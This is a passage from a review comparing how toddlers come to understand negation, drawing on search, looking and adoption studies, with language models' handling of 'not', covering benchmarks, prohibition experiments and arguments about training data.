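Szabó and Kovács returned to the search task, but with Hungarian infants and shorter sentences. An experimenter hid a toy called Bobó in one of two identical cups. She then looked into the empty cup and said either *Nincsen*, a single word for "it is not (here)", or *Nem itt van*, "it is not here". She also lifted the other cup, without looking inside, so that both cups got some attention. Hungarian is useful because it has a special word for absence, *nincsen*, as well as a general "not", *nem*, which can negate any statement.

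| Age | *Nincsen* | *Nem itt van* | Infant sees that the cup is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 51% | 49% | 70% |
| 18 months | 66% | 61% | – |

The 18-month-olds beat chance with both forms of negation. In the *nincsen* game, 25 of the 30 infants chose correctly on the first trial, so they can't have learned during the game to avoid the cup the experimenter commented on. The 15-month-olds were at chance with both forms. But a separate group of 15-month-olds did well when the experimenter turned the empty cup upside down instead of speaking, so the game itself was not too hard for them.

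The average makes the result for *nem itt van* look more secure than it is. The 18-month-olds were right 76% of the time when the toy was in the same cup as on the previous trial, but only 48% of the time when it had moved. Infants often search where they last found something, but this habit can't explain the whole result. Infants who relied on it alone and were right 76% of the time when the toy stayed put would be right about 24% of the time when it moved. The 18-month-olds did much better than that, so the sentence probably helped them. The 15-month-olds, at 62% and 41%, look much more like infants who follow the habit and get nothing from the words.

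### Why the methods give different ages

| Study | Language | What the child had to do | Succeeded at | Did not succeed at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feiman and colleagues (2017) | English | Search after a clue naming a container | 27 months | 20 and 24 months |
| Austin and colleagues | English | Search after an adult answers a question | 24 months | 21 months |
| De Carvalho and Dautriche | English | Learn a new word | 20 months | – |
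| Szabó and Kovács | Hungarian | Search after a short clue | 18 months | 15 months |
| De Carvalho and colleagues | French | Look at a video | 18 months | – |

The wording of the sentences probably explains much of the difference in results between the search tasks. To use "It's not in the bucket", a child has to know the word "bucket", understand the whole phrase and apply "not" to it. The word "bucket" also draws attention to the wrong place. *Nincsen* avoids all of these difficulties. *Nem itt van* has some of them, because its last two words mean "it is here" on their own. This may be why the infants who heard it relied more on where they had last found the toy.

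Looking is also easier than searching. A child watching the penguin only has to notice that a sentence clashes with what is in view, while a child hunting for a ball has to remember the clue, avoid the container it mentions and go to the other one. A child could plausibly notice the clash some months before managing the search.

The gap between 24 and 27 months in the two English search studies may come from which children stayed in the sample. Austin and colleagues mixed positive and negative clues, so children had to alternate between going to the named container and avoiding it. Many gave up or went to the same side every time. By Feiman and colleagues' count, Austin's team excluded 37% of its participants, compared with 9% in the American experiments, which presented the two kinds of clue in separate blocks. If the excluded children were mostly those who understood least, those who remained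 would seem to succeed at a younger age.

"Success" here means that a group's average was reliably above chance, not that every child in it understood. In one of the American experiments, 24-month-olds were right on 62% of negative trials, and the researchers called this marginal. The Hungarian 18-month-olds were right on 61% of trials with *nem itt van*, and this counted as success because their individual scores varied less. Part of the nine-month difference between the youngest and oldest ages in the table therefore depends on where the statistical threshold falls. The threshold doesn't explain all of the difference, because American 20-month-olds scored only around 40%, which wouldn't count as success under any threshold.

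### A missing concept or a missing word

Children who say "no" at 15 months do not understand it as a reversal until months later. They might not yet have the concept of negation, or they might have it but not yet know that "no" and "not" express it. Psychologists call the second problem mapping.

Even newborns do something like negation, so the claim that young children lack the concept needs qualifying. An infant who looks longer at a new picture has in some way registered that it is not the old one. Feiman and colleagues argue that such a comparison may be confined to one mental process. A young child might still lack a "not" that combines freely with other thoughts, which the child would need to think that the ball is not in the bucket or that the dog is not asleep. On this view, toddlers rely on narrower ideas such as refusal and absence until the general concept develops at around two.

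According to the mapping account, "not" is hard to learn because nothing in a scene looks like it. A child can learn "ball" by hearing it when a ball is in view. To learn "not", the child has to compare "The ball is in the bucket" with "The ball is not in the bucket" and work out what "not" changes. This requires understanding the rest of the sentence, and most children under two know too few words and too little grammar to do so. The account would also explain why children come to understand "no" and "not" together, since learning either word requires the same knowledge.

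A detailed study of one English-speaking family by Cameron-Faulkner and colleagues (2007) found that denial, or saying that something is false, was the parents' second most common use of negation, just behind prohibition. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that parents rarely use negation for denial. Nor can the trouble be that children mostly hear "no" as a ban, because they should then understand "not" sooner. Over half of the parents' uses of "no" were prohibitions, but only 6% of their uses of "not" were.

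In 2017 Feiman and colleagues thought that the evidence could not decide between the two accounts. But they said that if children mastered negation much earlier in another language, this would count against the concept arriving at 24 months. The French and Hungarian results at 18 months do show earlier mastery, and the English result at 20 months also suggests that the concept arrives before 24 months. If the concept does develop late, many children seem to have it by about 18 months.

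Szabó and Kovács argue that infants may have a general concept of negation from early on. If children built this concept out of a narrower idea of absence, they should understand *nincsen*, the special word for absence, before they understand *nem*. Instead, 18-month-olds understood both words, and 15-month-olds understood neither.

This argument is suggestive, but it rests on tests at two ages three months apart, which would not detect infants learning *nincsen* at 16 months and *nem* at 17. Among the 15-month-olds, eight scored above 50% with *nincsen* only and two with *nem itt van* only. This difference is well within what chance would produce, but it is in the direction of absence coming first. Both sentences were also about a toy that was missing from a cup, so an infant might understand both with only an idea of absence. Szabó and Kovács reply that 15-month-olds could already use the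 sight of an empty cup and still failed with the word that means "absent". That shows the word was hard to learn, but not what concept the infants attached to it once they had learned it.

### Children who learn English after adoption

Toddlers' thinking develops as they learn to talk, so it is hard to tell whether language or thought is holding them back. Studying children adopted from abroad is one way to separate the two. McDermott-Hinman, Zimmerman and colleagues followed eight children aged between two years five months and five years six months when they joined English-speaking families. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman describe the results.

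Most of these children had probably understood negation in their first language, but they had to start again with English. The researchers matched each of them with a younger child who was learning English from birth and whose utterances were about as long. They then counted how often the children in each group rejected things, remarked that something was absent and denied statements.

The toddlers and the adopted preschoolers both began mostly with rejections, and denials took over at about the same rate as the children's utterances grew longer. The order that Bloom and Pea observed appears even in the preschoolers, who are likely to have the concept already. If toddlers denied so little because they lacked the concept, the adopted children should have started making denials at an earlier stage of their English. This is a further reason not to infer a child's concept of negation from how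 the child uses the word.

The researchers saw no difference, but with only eight children they could have missed one. Even if the finding holds up, it shows only that a late-developing concept isn't needed to explain the order in which children use negation. The concept could still develop late in toddlers, while they are learning the words.

Gomes (2024), in *How to Learn Nothing*, argues for the mapping account with evidence from adults. Adults certainly have the concept of negation, but they had similar difficulty when they had to guess negation words from silenced videos.

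### Ruling things out before language

If infants can reason with "not" before they understand the word, lacking the concept can't be what delays them. So researchers have looked for reasoning by exclusion in infants, which has the form "A or B; not A; so B". The reasoner first rules out A, which requires something like negation, and then becomes more confident of B, which requires something like "or".

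Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues (2018) showed infants a film of a snake and a ball that look the same from the top. A screen hides both, and a cup dips behind it and comes out holding one of them, with only the top visible. Then the snake peeps out from behind the screen, and an adult concludes that the ball must be in the cup. At this moment, 12-month-olds shifted their gaze to the cup, and their pupils widened more than those of infants who had seen which object the cup picked up. They also looked longer if the cup turned out to hold a snake.

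Feiman, Mody and Carey (2022), in *The development of reasoning by exclusion in infancy*, accept that the infants worked out what was in the cup but question whether they ruled anything out. An infant might remember that there was one snake and one ball. When the snake appears, the ball's location and the cup's contents are still unknown, so the infant matches the ball to the cup. An infant who did this would never have considered that the snake might be in the cup, and would not have needed "not".

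Searching for a single toy in one of two places doesn't allow this kind of matching. In the 2022 experiments, the experimenter turned over one of two buckets and shook it to show that it was empty. The 14-month-olds then chose the correct bucket 44% of the time, and the 17-month-olds 51% of the time. In an experiment by Mody and Carey (2016), 23-month-olds chose correctly 79% of the time.

The younger infants may have just been attending to the bucket that the experimenter had handled, so the researchers ran another version in which she drew attention to both buckets. They also used a toy that lights up when certain blocks are on it. Two blocks together turn the toy on, one of them alone does nothing, and the child has to try the other. Across both kinds of task, 15-month-olds failed, 17-month-olds had fragile success, and 20-month-olds succeeded robustly.

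This result conflicts with the one from Hungary, where 15-month-olds avoided the empty cup 70% of the time. Both teams ran versions that drew attention to both containers, so that can't explain the conflict. A more likely explanation is the effort required. The Hungarian infants sat at a table while the experimenter pushed two cups within reach, about 20 centimetres apart. The American infants started six feet away and had to make their way to one of two buckets. If the extra effort affected their choices, the American tests underestimate what 15-month-olds can work out, but nobody has shown that distance is the cause.

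A child looking for a sticker can avoid an empty cup without reasoning "A or B; not A; so B". The child may think "maybe it's in this one" and, separately, "maybe it's in that one". Seeing that the first cup is empty then removes one "maybe" and leaves the other as uncertain as before. Mody and Carey tested this by hiding one sticker in each of two pairs of cups. When one cup turns out to be empty, the other cup in its pair must hold a sticker, while each cup in the other pair has only an even chance. Two-year-olds almost never chose the empty cup, but they showed no preference for the certain one, so they could rule out one option without becoming surer of the other.

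Ruling out an option is the step that matters for the dispute about negation, but it doesn't require the full concept. It only requires recognising that "the cup is empty" and "the cup contains the toy" can't both be true. Apes do the task almost perfectly from the first trial, without any language. An infant who does the same may understand contraries without yet understanding negation.

McDermott-Hinman and Feiman suggest how the full concept could grow out of this partial one. A child first learns that red excludes blue, green and other colors. "Not red" can then stand for everything that red excludes, which makes it the negation of "red" rather than another contrary such as "blue".

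They also propose a test of whether children instead build negation out of rejection and absence. English uses "no" for all of these, which might prompt a child to look for what they have in common, whereas Tagalog uses separate words. If children build the general concept from the narrower ones, they should find it harder to learn in Tagalog. It would count against this idea if children understood *hindi*, the general Tagalog negator, earlier than English "no". Hungarian infants' success with *nem* at 18 months looks like similar evidence against it. But they heard much shorter sentences than the English-learning children did, so a fair comparison would need the same task and equally simple sentences in both languages.

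## Whether children and models are tested on the same ability

Language models fail some questions that adults find trivial, such as naming a city that is not the capital of Spain. It is much less clear whether they are worse than toddlers at negation, because researchers have rarely given both the same task. In tests, toddlers usually choose between two things they can see, while models often have to recall a fact, reject it and come up with an alternative.

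### Two tasks side by side

The table compares the search game that Feiman and colleagues played with toddlers to the questions that Yoon and colleagues asked models.

| | Toddlers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "It's not in the bucket." | "What is not the capital of Spain?" |
| Knowledge required | The words in the clue | Which city is the capital |
| Acceptable answers | One, the other container, which is in view | Any other city |
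| Score from ignoring only the "not" | 0% | 0% |
| Score from choosing at random | 50% | Close to 100%, since almost any random city differs from the original answer |
| Mistakes on the positive version | Common, and the negative score does not correct for them | Researchers leave these questions out |

These differences make the scores hard to compare. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer 60% of the time, and 27-month-olds who heard "It's not in the bucket" searched correctly 66% of the time. But a child who guesses will still be right on half of the trials. If the children understood some clues and guessed on the rest, they could score 66% by understanding only about a third of the clues. If they instead searched the bucket whenever they missed the "not", they must have understood about two thirds.

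The children also made mistakes that had nothing to do with negation, since even the 27-month-olds got more than a fifth of the positive clues wrong. They did about as well with negative clues when the experimenter said "No, it's not", so negation added little or no difficulty in that version.

This is probably the best evidence that toddlers do something models can't, because models are much less accurate on negative prompts than on positive ones. The six open-weight models that Zhou and colleagues tested without reasoning had accuracies of around 50% on negative prompts. On positive prompts, all six scored at least 88.7% when the researchers averaged over several right and wrong answers per prompt. Averaging typically changed accuracy on negative prompts by at most about six percentage points, so the gap doesn't depend on which words the researchers compared.

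But the models had a harder task. Completing "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" requires knowledge of which animals are amphibians, and the prompt doesn't list the options. A closer match to the search game would be to tell a model that a ball is in either a bucket or a truck, add that it is not in the bucket, and ask where it is.

Some of Yoon and colleagues' questions are closer to the toddlers' task because they are about pictures. To answer "What is not the color of the clean shirt?", a model can look at the shirt instead of relying on memory. On this set, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer 61.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 73.7%, compared with averages of 42.4% and 54.8% on the text benchmarks. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from having to recall the fact rather than from the "not". However, the two sets of questions differ in other ways, and even with pictures the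 model has to name a colour without being given options.

### Whether children pass what models fail

A toddler can also pass the search game without fully understanding negation. With only two containers, "not in the bucket" and "in the truck" point to the same place, so the game can't show whether a child knows the difference between a negation and a contrary. *A Continuity in Logical Development* also raises the possibility that toddlers treat the negative clue as "avoid that location" and search elsewhere without any logical inference.

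In an experiment in *Epistemology for Beginners*, 11 of 13 two-year-olds used a negated statement about one box to choose the other. But in a task about a puppet's false assertion, 10 of the same 13 children followed the puppet's advice. Eight children passed the negation task and failed the one about falsity, and none did the reverse. So a two-year-old may be able to use "not" to rule out a box but still have trouble with the idea that a statement is false. The puppet task may also be harder for other reasons, such as young children's willingness to trust what others say.

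If "avoid the place they mention" is enough to pass, toddlers may also be relying on a shortcut. Theirs would be better than the models' because it depends on the "not", but it wouldn't help with most of the sentences that models get wrong.

For those sentences, the nearest evidence often comes from older children. One source is the Test for Reception of Grammar, which Dorothy Bishop designed for children aged 4 to 12. The child hears a sentence and chooses one of four pictures. ROAR, a Stanford reading-assessment project that has adapted the test, lists "The boy is not running" among its easiest item types.

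Later items are harder. For "The box but not the chair is red", the pictures show every combination of red and yellow. A child who ignores the "not" might choose the picture where both objects are red, and one who applies it too widely might choose the picture where neither is. The item therefore tests whether a child understands the scope of negation, though it is not a test for toddlers.

| What models get wrong | Nearest evidence from children | How close is the match? |
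|---|---|---|
| Repeating the original answer | By 27 months, children search the other of two containers | Partial. The children don't need to recall a fact or think of an alternative |
| Negating only part of a sentence | The grammar test has items such as "The box but not the chair is red" | Partial. The test is for ages 4 to 12 and uses pictures |
| Confusing a negation with a contrary | The two-container game can't reveal this mistake | None |
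| Failing to reverse an implication ("no dog" implies "no poodle") | The search and looking studies don't test it | None |
| Losing track of several negations | The grammar test includes "Neither the dog nor the ball is brown" | Weak. This sentence negates two things but doesn't put one negation inside another |

Only the top row of the table is directly relevant to toddlers. Adults are a more sensible standard for the other failures, and the two best models did better than the average adult on the test by So and colleagues.

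### Being told not to do something

Prohibition seems a promising use of negation for comparing children and models. It is among the earliest uses in Choi's 1988 study of children's speech, and people often give chatbots instructions such as "Do not mention the price".

A toddler who obeys "No!" may not have processed a negated sentence. Förster, Saunders and colleagues (2018), in *Robots Learning to Say 'No'*, asked people to teach a childlike robot to speak. When the teachers forbade something, their negation words stood out in tone and rhythm from the rest of their speech. A child could learn from these cues that a sharp "no" means stop. "Don't touch the red one" is more demanding because the child has to work out what is still allowed.

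Such instructions still take effort at age 11. In *Negation Processing in Children with ADHD* (2021), Dudschig, Kaup and colleagues showed 29 German-speaking children the phrases "now left", "not left", "now right" and "not right". The children had to press the key each phrase indicated, such as the right key for "not left". Twelve of the children had ADHD, which often makes it harder to hold back a response.

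| | "Now left" or "now right" | "Not left" or "not right" |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 1,233 ms | 1,418 ms |
| Errors | 3.66% | 6.36% |

Negation slowed the children with ADHD more than the others, which fits the idea that understanding "not" draws on the same inhibition as stopping an action. But the children with ADHD made more errors on instructions both with and without negation, and negation did not reliably widen that difference. The result is tentative at best, because this was a pilot study with only 12 children with ADHD.

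Adults are slower with negation too. In experiments from the 1970s, Clark and Chase found that adults took longer to check a sentence against a picture when the sentence contained a negation. Dudschig and Kaup found that students doing the left-right task were slower and made more errors with negation. Students still had difficulty when the task used pictorial signs instead of words, so part of the difficulty may come from having to reverse an instruction rather than from the word "not".

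The main difference between the children in this study and the models is that the children were slow but usually right, pressing the correct key about 94% of the time after a negated instruction. *Grasping the Alternative* describes an experiment with younger children, aged four and five, who chose between two objects after a puppet told them "The next item is not candy." The researchers there also expected high accuracy, so they concentrated on the children's speed and gaze. A model that has to answer immediately can't take extra time over a negative sentence as people can.

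Negated instructions can also backfire. Dudschig and colleagues describe an experiment by Wegner and colleagues in which people had to hold a pendulum still. Those told not to let it move sideways tended to let it move that way. Psychologists call this an ironic effect. The best-known example is that trying not to think about a white bear can bring one to mind.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) looked for ironic effects in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. Each of about 5,000 prompts named a topic, such as a trip to Paris, told the model not to mention a particular word, such as "Eiffel", and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. The researchers then measured the probability of the forbidden word as the next token, so the models did no reasoning first.

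Instructing models not to use a word reportedly made that word more probable. The effect was strongest when the distracting text was about the topic, weaker when it was grammatical filler, and weakest when it repeated the surrounding content. GPT-OSS-20B was an exception, showing little or no effect.

The baseline makes this result hard to interpret. The researchers compared the word's probability with its probability after the longest distracting texts, assuming the instruction had lost most of its effect by then. But a word that has just appeared in a text is often more likely to appear again, whether or not "do not mention" came before it. The researchers needed prompts that contained the word without forbidding it to isolate the effect of the "not", but their neutral prompts left out the whole instruction. Several models, including GPT-2 Small, also had no training in following instructions,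 so there was little reason to expect them to follow this one.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, included the missing comparison. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 136 writing tasks, such as describing an arctic environment, and varied what the prompt said about a target such as "white bear":

| Instruction | Responses that named the target |
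|---|---|
| Include it | 48.3% |
| No instruction about it | 10.0% |
| Do not mention something unrelated | 12.3% |
| Do not mention it | 0% |

On these figures, the model never named the target when told not to, and the prohibition did not backfire. But the 0% may overstate how well the model obeyed, because the researchers excluded responses that named the target from their analyses of the "do not mention" prompts. If they did this before counting, the figure had to be zero.

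Responses were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden idea when the prompt ruled it out than when the prompt didn't bring it up. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. Ramnauth and Scassellati could also detect the idea in the model's internal activity, but it was weaker overall than when the prompt asked for it, whereas in a full white bear effect it would have been stronger.

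None of this is strong evidence about whether models understand "not" as well as a child does. Ramnauth and Scassellati point out that negating a statement changes the conditions under which it is true, while an instruction to avoid a topic is about what to say. Someone can fully understand such an instruction and still mention the topic. The human white bear effect also concerns thoughts, and most people can easily avoid saying "white bear" aloud.

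### Children's kinds of negation in language models

Laverghetta and Licato (2022), in *Developmental Negation Processing in Transformer Language Models*, made the most direct attempt to connect research on child language with research on language models. They asked whether models handle some of the kinds of negation in children's speech better than others, and whether these are the kinds that children use first.

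They took inference questions from two existing collections. To sort the negated ones, they adapted rules that Liu and Jasbi had written for tagging negation in recorded conversations with children:

| Category | What the rule looks for | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | "don't have" | 520 |
| Existence | "there" followed by a negation | 2,723 |
| Labeling | "That's not a …" or "It's not a …" | 1,104 |
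| Prohibition | "don't …" with no subject | 400 |
| Inability | "can't" or "couldn't" | 682 |
| Epistemic | "don't know", "don't think" or "don't remember" | 936 |
| Rejection | "don't like" or "don't want" | 856 |

The models were BERT and RoBERTa, each in two sizes, and two smaller relatives of RoBERTa called MiniBERTa and BabyBERTa. MiniBERTa was trained on 10 million tokens of text, and BabyBERTa on 5 million tokens of speech to children. All are small by current standards, and none writes out reasoning before it answers.

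In the first experiment, Laverghetta and Licato trained the models on about 730,000 questions without negation, so that the models would learn the task but nothing new about "not". The models then did best on possession and labeling, and rejection was generally among their worst categories. Children show nearly the opposite pattern, since they reject things early, and labeling resembles denial, which comes later.

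BabyBERTa was the exception. Rejection and labeling were among its best categories, and existence and prohibition were among its worst. Laverghetta and Licato say this is quite a good match for the order Liu and Jasbi found in children's speech. But it doesn't fit Choi's order, which begins with nonexistence and prohibition.

The second experiment tested whether learning one kind of negation helps with others, as it would if they shared a single concept. The researchers trained each model further on one category and tested it on all seven. For most models, the training helped only with the category they were trained on. BabyBERTa again differed, improving on most of the others too. In a third experiment, the researchers trained the models on the categories one after another. Accuracy on labeling and prohibition improved most when the models were trained directly on them, but accuracy on rejection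 sometimes fell after training on rejection.

Training on speech to children may lead a model to handle negation in a more childlike way, but BabyBERTa is only one small model, and it differs from RoBERTa in size as well as training data. Speech to children may also contain many uses of "want" and "like", which would make the rejection questions easier for BabyBERTa regardless of what it had learned about negation.

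A bigger problem is that the categories share names with children's uses of negation but don't involve the same behavior. One question in the rejection category asks whether "I didn't want to be overheard" follows from "I lowered my voice". A model has to guess at a motive to answer it, whereas a toddler who pushes away a spoon and says "No!" is refusing something. The prohibition questions are stranger still, because a command such as "don't run into the carts" can't be true or false, so it is unclear how it could follow from anything. In contrast, the labeling example pairs "Not orders, no" with "It is not orders", which a model could match almost word for word.

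The study therefore shows that these older models did better on some negative sentence patterns than on others, but it provides little evidence about whether models do better on the functions of negation that children master early.

### Giving models children's tests

A better approach is to give models and children the same items. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) did this with six tests of language, mathematics and reasoning. It compared 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany with vision-language models, which process pictures as well as text. The commercial models were GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Models with a reasoning mode could use it before answering.

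In one of the tests, the child or model matches a sentence to one of four pictures. According to Cardinal, in *Sentence Understanding*, this test adapts and extends the grammar test that contains "The boy is not running". Models did relatively well on the picture test. The larger models' errors were more like those of the most able children, while the smallest models' errors were more like those of less able children, who were often younger. Sentence types that were relatively hard for children also tended to be relatively hard for models.

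These results are encouraging for the models, but Tan and colleagues don't single out negation in their discussion. A model could do well overall and still fail on "not". The youngest children in the study were also three years older than toddlers are when they learn to understand the word. Small models' scores depended heavily on how the researchers worded and laid out the task. A Qwen model with 2 billion parameters got between 43.4% and 64.6% of the sentences right, depending on the prompt.

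An earlier study, *DevBench* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2024), was less favorable to the models. It gave the grammar test to older vision-language models and compared their answers with those of 514 children aged 11 and 12. On a scale where 0 means identical patterns of answers, two halves of the group of children differed by 0.028. The closest model differed from the children by 0.576, and an untrained model by 0.908. A model trained on video from a camera worn by an infant did no better than the untrained one, at 0.911. Most of the wrong pictures tested word order, however, so these figures too are weak evidence about negation.

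Other researchers have tested vision-language models on negation, but not with items from experiments on children. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) used 79,000 examples from collections of photographs, videos and medical images. In some, models had to choose the right caption when captions contained negations, and they often did no better than chance. *NegVQA* (2025) reports that 20 models had substantial trouble with negated questions about pictures, and that performance first fell and then rose as models got larger. Choosing among captions or answers is closer to a toddler's task than naming a city from memory. But the models are from 2025 or earlier, and medical scans are very different from the simple scenes used with toddlers, such as a ball in a bucket.

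Models trained only on speech to children would be a fairer comparison with children, but researchers have mostly tested them on grammar. A typical test has the model choose between a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, which it can do without tracking how "not" changes whether a sentence is true. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) notes that BabyBERTa matched RoBERTa on one such test after training on 5 million words, compared with RoBERTa's 30 billion.

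Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026) built a properly matched test in *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, although for words such as "a" and "the" rather than negation. They took standards that researchers had already established with children, covering both grammar and the use of these words in conversation, and wrote prompts that measure the same things in models. No model trained on a child-sized amount of language met both standards, but some very large models did.

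A similar test of negation would take its standards from the toddler studies. It would need positive and negative versions of each clue, as in the original search game. Adding a third container for both children and models would also help. "It's not in the bucket" would then leave two possible locations, so neither children nor models could pass by taking "not in the bucket" to mean "in the truck".

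## The case that the training text is the cause

Language models learn about "not" mostly from text, so flaws in that text could explain why they handle it badly. Proponents of this view say that the text contains too few negative sentences, and that in those sentences the other words predict what comes next almost as well without the "not". A model could then become very good at predicting text while largely ignoring negation.

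Petcu and colleagues list the scarcity of negation in text crawled from the web as one possible reason for models' poor performance. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) suggest that BERT often ignores a "not" because its pretraining didn't expose it to cases where adding or removing a negation changes what a passage means and whether it makes sense.

Scarcity turns out to be a poor explanation. The claim about what the negations do is more promising, but harder to test.

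### How common negation is in writing

Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, ran a program that detects negation on several large collections of English:

| Text | Sentences with a negation |
|---|---|
| Written conversations | 29.9% |
| Film reviews | 29.0% |
| Books from Project Gutenberg | 28.5% |
| Spoken conversations | 27.4% |
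| Book reviews | 22.6% |
| Wikipedia | 8.7% |

The program also counts prefixes and suffixes, as in "impossible" and "careless", and verbs such as "deny", so the share of sentences with a plain "no" or "not" is lower. But negation is clearly not rare in ordinary English. Petcu and colleagues cite this study for their claim about crawled text, but the study didn't measure crawled text. Wikipedia is the only source in the table where negation is unusual.

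Negation is scarcer in the datasets used to train models on particular tasks and to grade them. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) extended the count to eight more of these datasets. In both studies the researchers also read examples by hand to see how many negations mattered. They called a negation unimportant if removing it would leave the right answer unchanged. For instance, "A man with no shirt on is performing with a baton" implies that a man is doing things with a baton, whether or not he is wearing a shirt.

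| Dataset | Task | Sentences with a negation | Unimportant negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 1.2% | 48% |
| MNLI | The same, with more varied text | 22.6% | 52% |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer multiple-choice questions | 14.5% | 45% |
| SST-2 | Judge whether a film review is favourable | 16.0% | 63% |
| QQP | Judge whether two questions mean the same | 8.1% | 97% |
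| QNLI | Judge whether a passage answers a question | 8.7% | 98% |
| WSC | Work out whom or what a pronoun refers to | 26.2% | 100% |

SNLI has few negations because its sentences started as picture captions, which describe what is in a picture rather than what is missing from it.

The 2022 study then trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on each dataset. On QNLI, it scored 0.92 out of 1 where the negation was unimportant and 0.67 where it was important. On CommonsenseQA, the scores were 0.62 and 0.47. The training-text view predicts this gap, because training does little to teach a model what "not" does if the model can get nearly every answer right without it.

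The results on QQP and CommonsenseQA fit this explanation less well. If training on unimportant negations teaches a model to ignore them, the damage should be much worse on QQP, where 97% of negations are unimportant, than on CommonsenseQA, where 45% are. But RoBERTa's score dropped by 21% on QQP and 24% on CommonsenseQA. The QQP figure is imprecise, because only about 26 of the 1,000 negated examples that Hossain and colleagues read had an important negation. They accept that the share of unimportant negations is only a weak guide to how badly a model will do.

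SNLI is better evidence that a dataset can cause trouble with negation. Its creators paid people to write sentences that contradicted a caption, and an easy way to do that is to add a "not". A negation word is therefore a strong hint that the answer is "contradiction", regardless of what the sentence means. Hossain and colleagues' 2020 paper describes an experiment by Wallace and colleagues (2019), who attached negation words to SNLI sentences that did not contradict the caption. The models' accuracy on these sentences fell almost to zero. They had evidently learned a shortcut from the way people had written the data.

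That result is from 2019, though, and concerns models trained on one dataset for one task. Developers pretrain chatbots on a much wider range of text, whose writers weren't trying to produce contradictions.

### What people do not write down

Even in varied text, some kinds of negative statement hardly ever appear. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) says that people don't usually state obvious facts, and links this to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, that speakers should be as informative as the conversation requires and no more. Researchers call the result reporting bias, meaning that text overrepresents what is unusual and leaves out much of what everyone knows.

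Reporting bias should affect negation badly. Many people have written that Madrid is the capital of Spain, but almost nobody has a reason to write that Seville, Oslo or any other city is not. Research on reporting bias mostly concerns other matters, such as the colours of objects, so extending it to negation is an inference, though a natural one.

The negative statements that people do write are also an unrepresentative sample. Writers tend to deny what a reader might have believed, which is the condition of plausible denial again. "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" is worth writing because many people think it is. A model predicting the word after "is not" will therefore often do well by choosing one closely associated with the topic. This lowers its score on tests like the one by Truong and colleagues. "Medicine" wrongly completes "An expectorant isn't a type of", while "fruit" would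 be correct, but ordinary text would hardly ever continue that way.

Reporting bias also affects people when language is their only source. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) mentions a study in which blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals matched the inadequate information in what sighted people say. This suggests that some errors come from the language a learner receives, whether the learner is a person or a model.

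But Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* that very large models can overcome some types of reporting bias from language alone. They asked models for the typical colours of objects. Earlier research had repeatedly found that smaller models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2 exaggerated the bias in their training text, but the much larger PaLM and GPT-3 did better. Colour may be an easier case than negation, because people do sometimes mention that a banana is yellow.

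### Why predicting the next word may teach little about "not"

Suppose a story contains either "The door was locked" or "The door was not locked", and Anna then walks up the path, puts down her bags and looks for her keys. Nearly all the words describing these actions could follow either sentence, so the "not" affects a model's next-word predictions only when she tries the handle.

Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that came next. Say that a model gives the right word at the handle a probability of 0.8 if it has kept track of the "not", and 0.4 if it hasn't. These numbers are invented, but they show the size of the reward:

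−ln(0.4) − (−ln(0.8)) = ln(2) ≈ 0.69

Keeping track of the "not" through the whole passage lowers the model's total penalty by 0.69. A single hard word anywhere in the passage that the model gives a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. Because training works to reduce the total penalty, it has more to gain from many other improvements than from handling negation.

Rezaei and Blanco offer their explanation as a hypothesis and don't count how often a negation in BERT's training text changes what follows, so how weak the signal is in real text remains an open question. A weak signal can also add up over billions of sentences. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested shifted their preferences in the right direction on more than 95% of pairs, so they had learned something about "not" from pretraining. A weak signal could at most explain why the shifts were often too small to change the answer.

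### More negations than any child hears

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a report on a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 6 to 21 million by their third birthday. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) uses a higher limit of about a million words a month, or 36 million by the same age. RoBERTa was trained on 30 billion words, over 800 times the 36-million-word limit, and developers of newer models generally use far more text.

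The number of negations is harder to estimate, but the gap is so large that rough figures are enough. Cameron-Faulkner, Lieven and Theakston (2007), in *What part of no do children not understand?*, counted every "no", "not" and "n't" that an English mother said to her son Brian in two sets of recordings. She said 246 in five hours when he was two years and one month old, and 404 in five hours when he was two years and eight months.

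Take the higher rate, about 81 an hour, and imagine that a child hears it for 12 hours a day from birth:

81 × 12 × 365 × 3 ≈ 1.1 million negations by the third birthday

This is surely too high, because no parent talks to a child all day at the rate of a recorded play session. For RoBERTa, assume that sentences average 25 words and that negation is only as common as in Wikipedia, which had the lowest rate of any general text in the first table:

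30 billion ÷ 25 × 0.087 ≈ 104 million sentences with a negation

Even if half of those sentences contain only a word like "impossible" or "deny", RoBERTa still saw around 50 million sentences with a "no" or "not", roughly 50 times what the child heard. Rarity alone therefore can't explain why RoBERTa did so much worse on important negations.

Models learn many things that are much rarer in their training text than "not". The larger models that Truong and colleagues tested had apparently learned that an expectorant is a medicine, though few sentences mention expectorants. This weakens the argument that the share of sentences containing negation matters more than the number, which rests on the idea that training adjusts a model to suit its text as a whole.

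### Contrast and consequence

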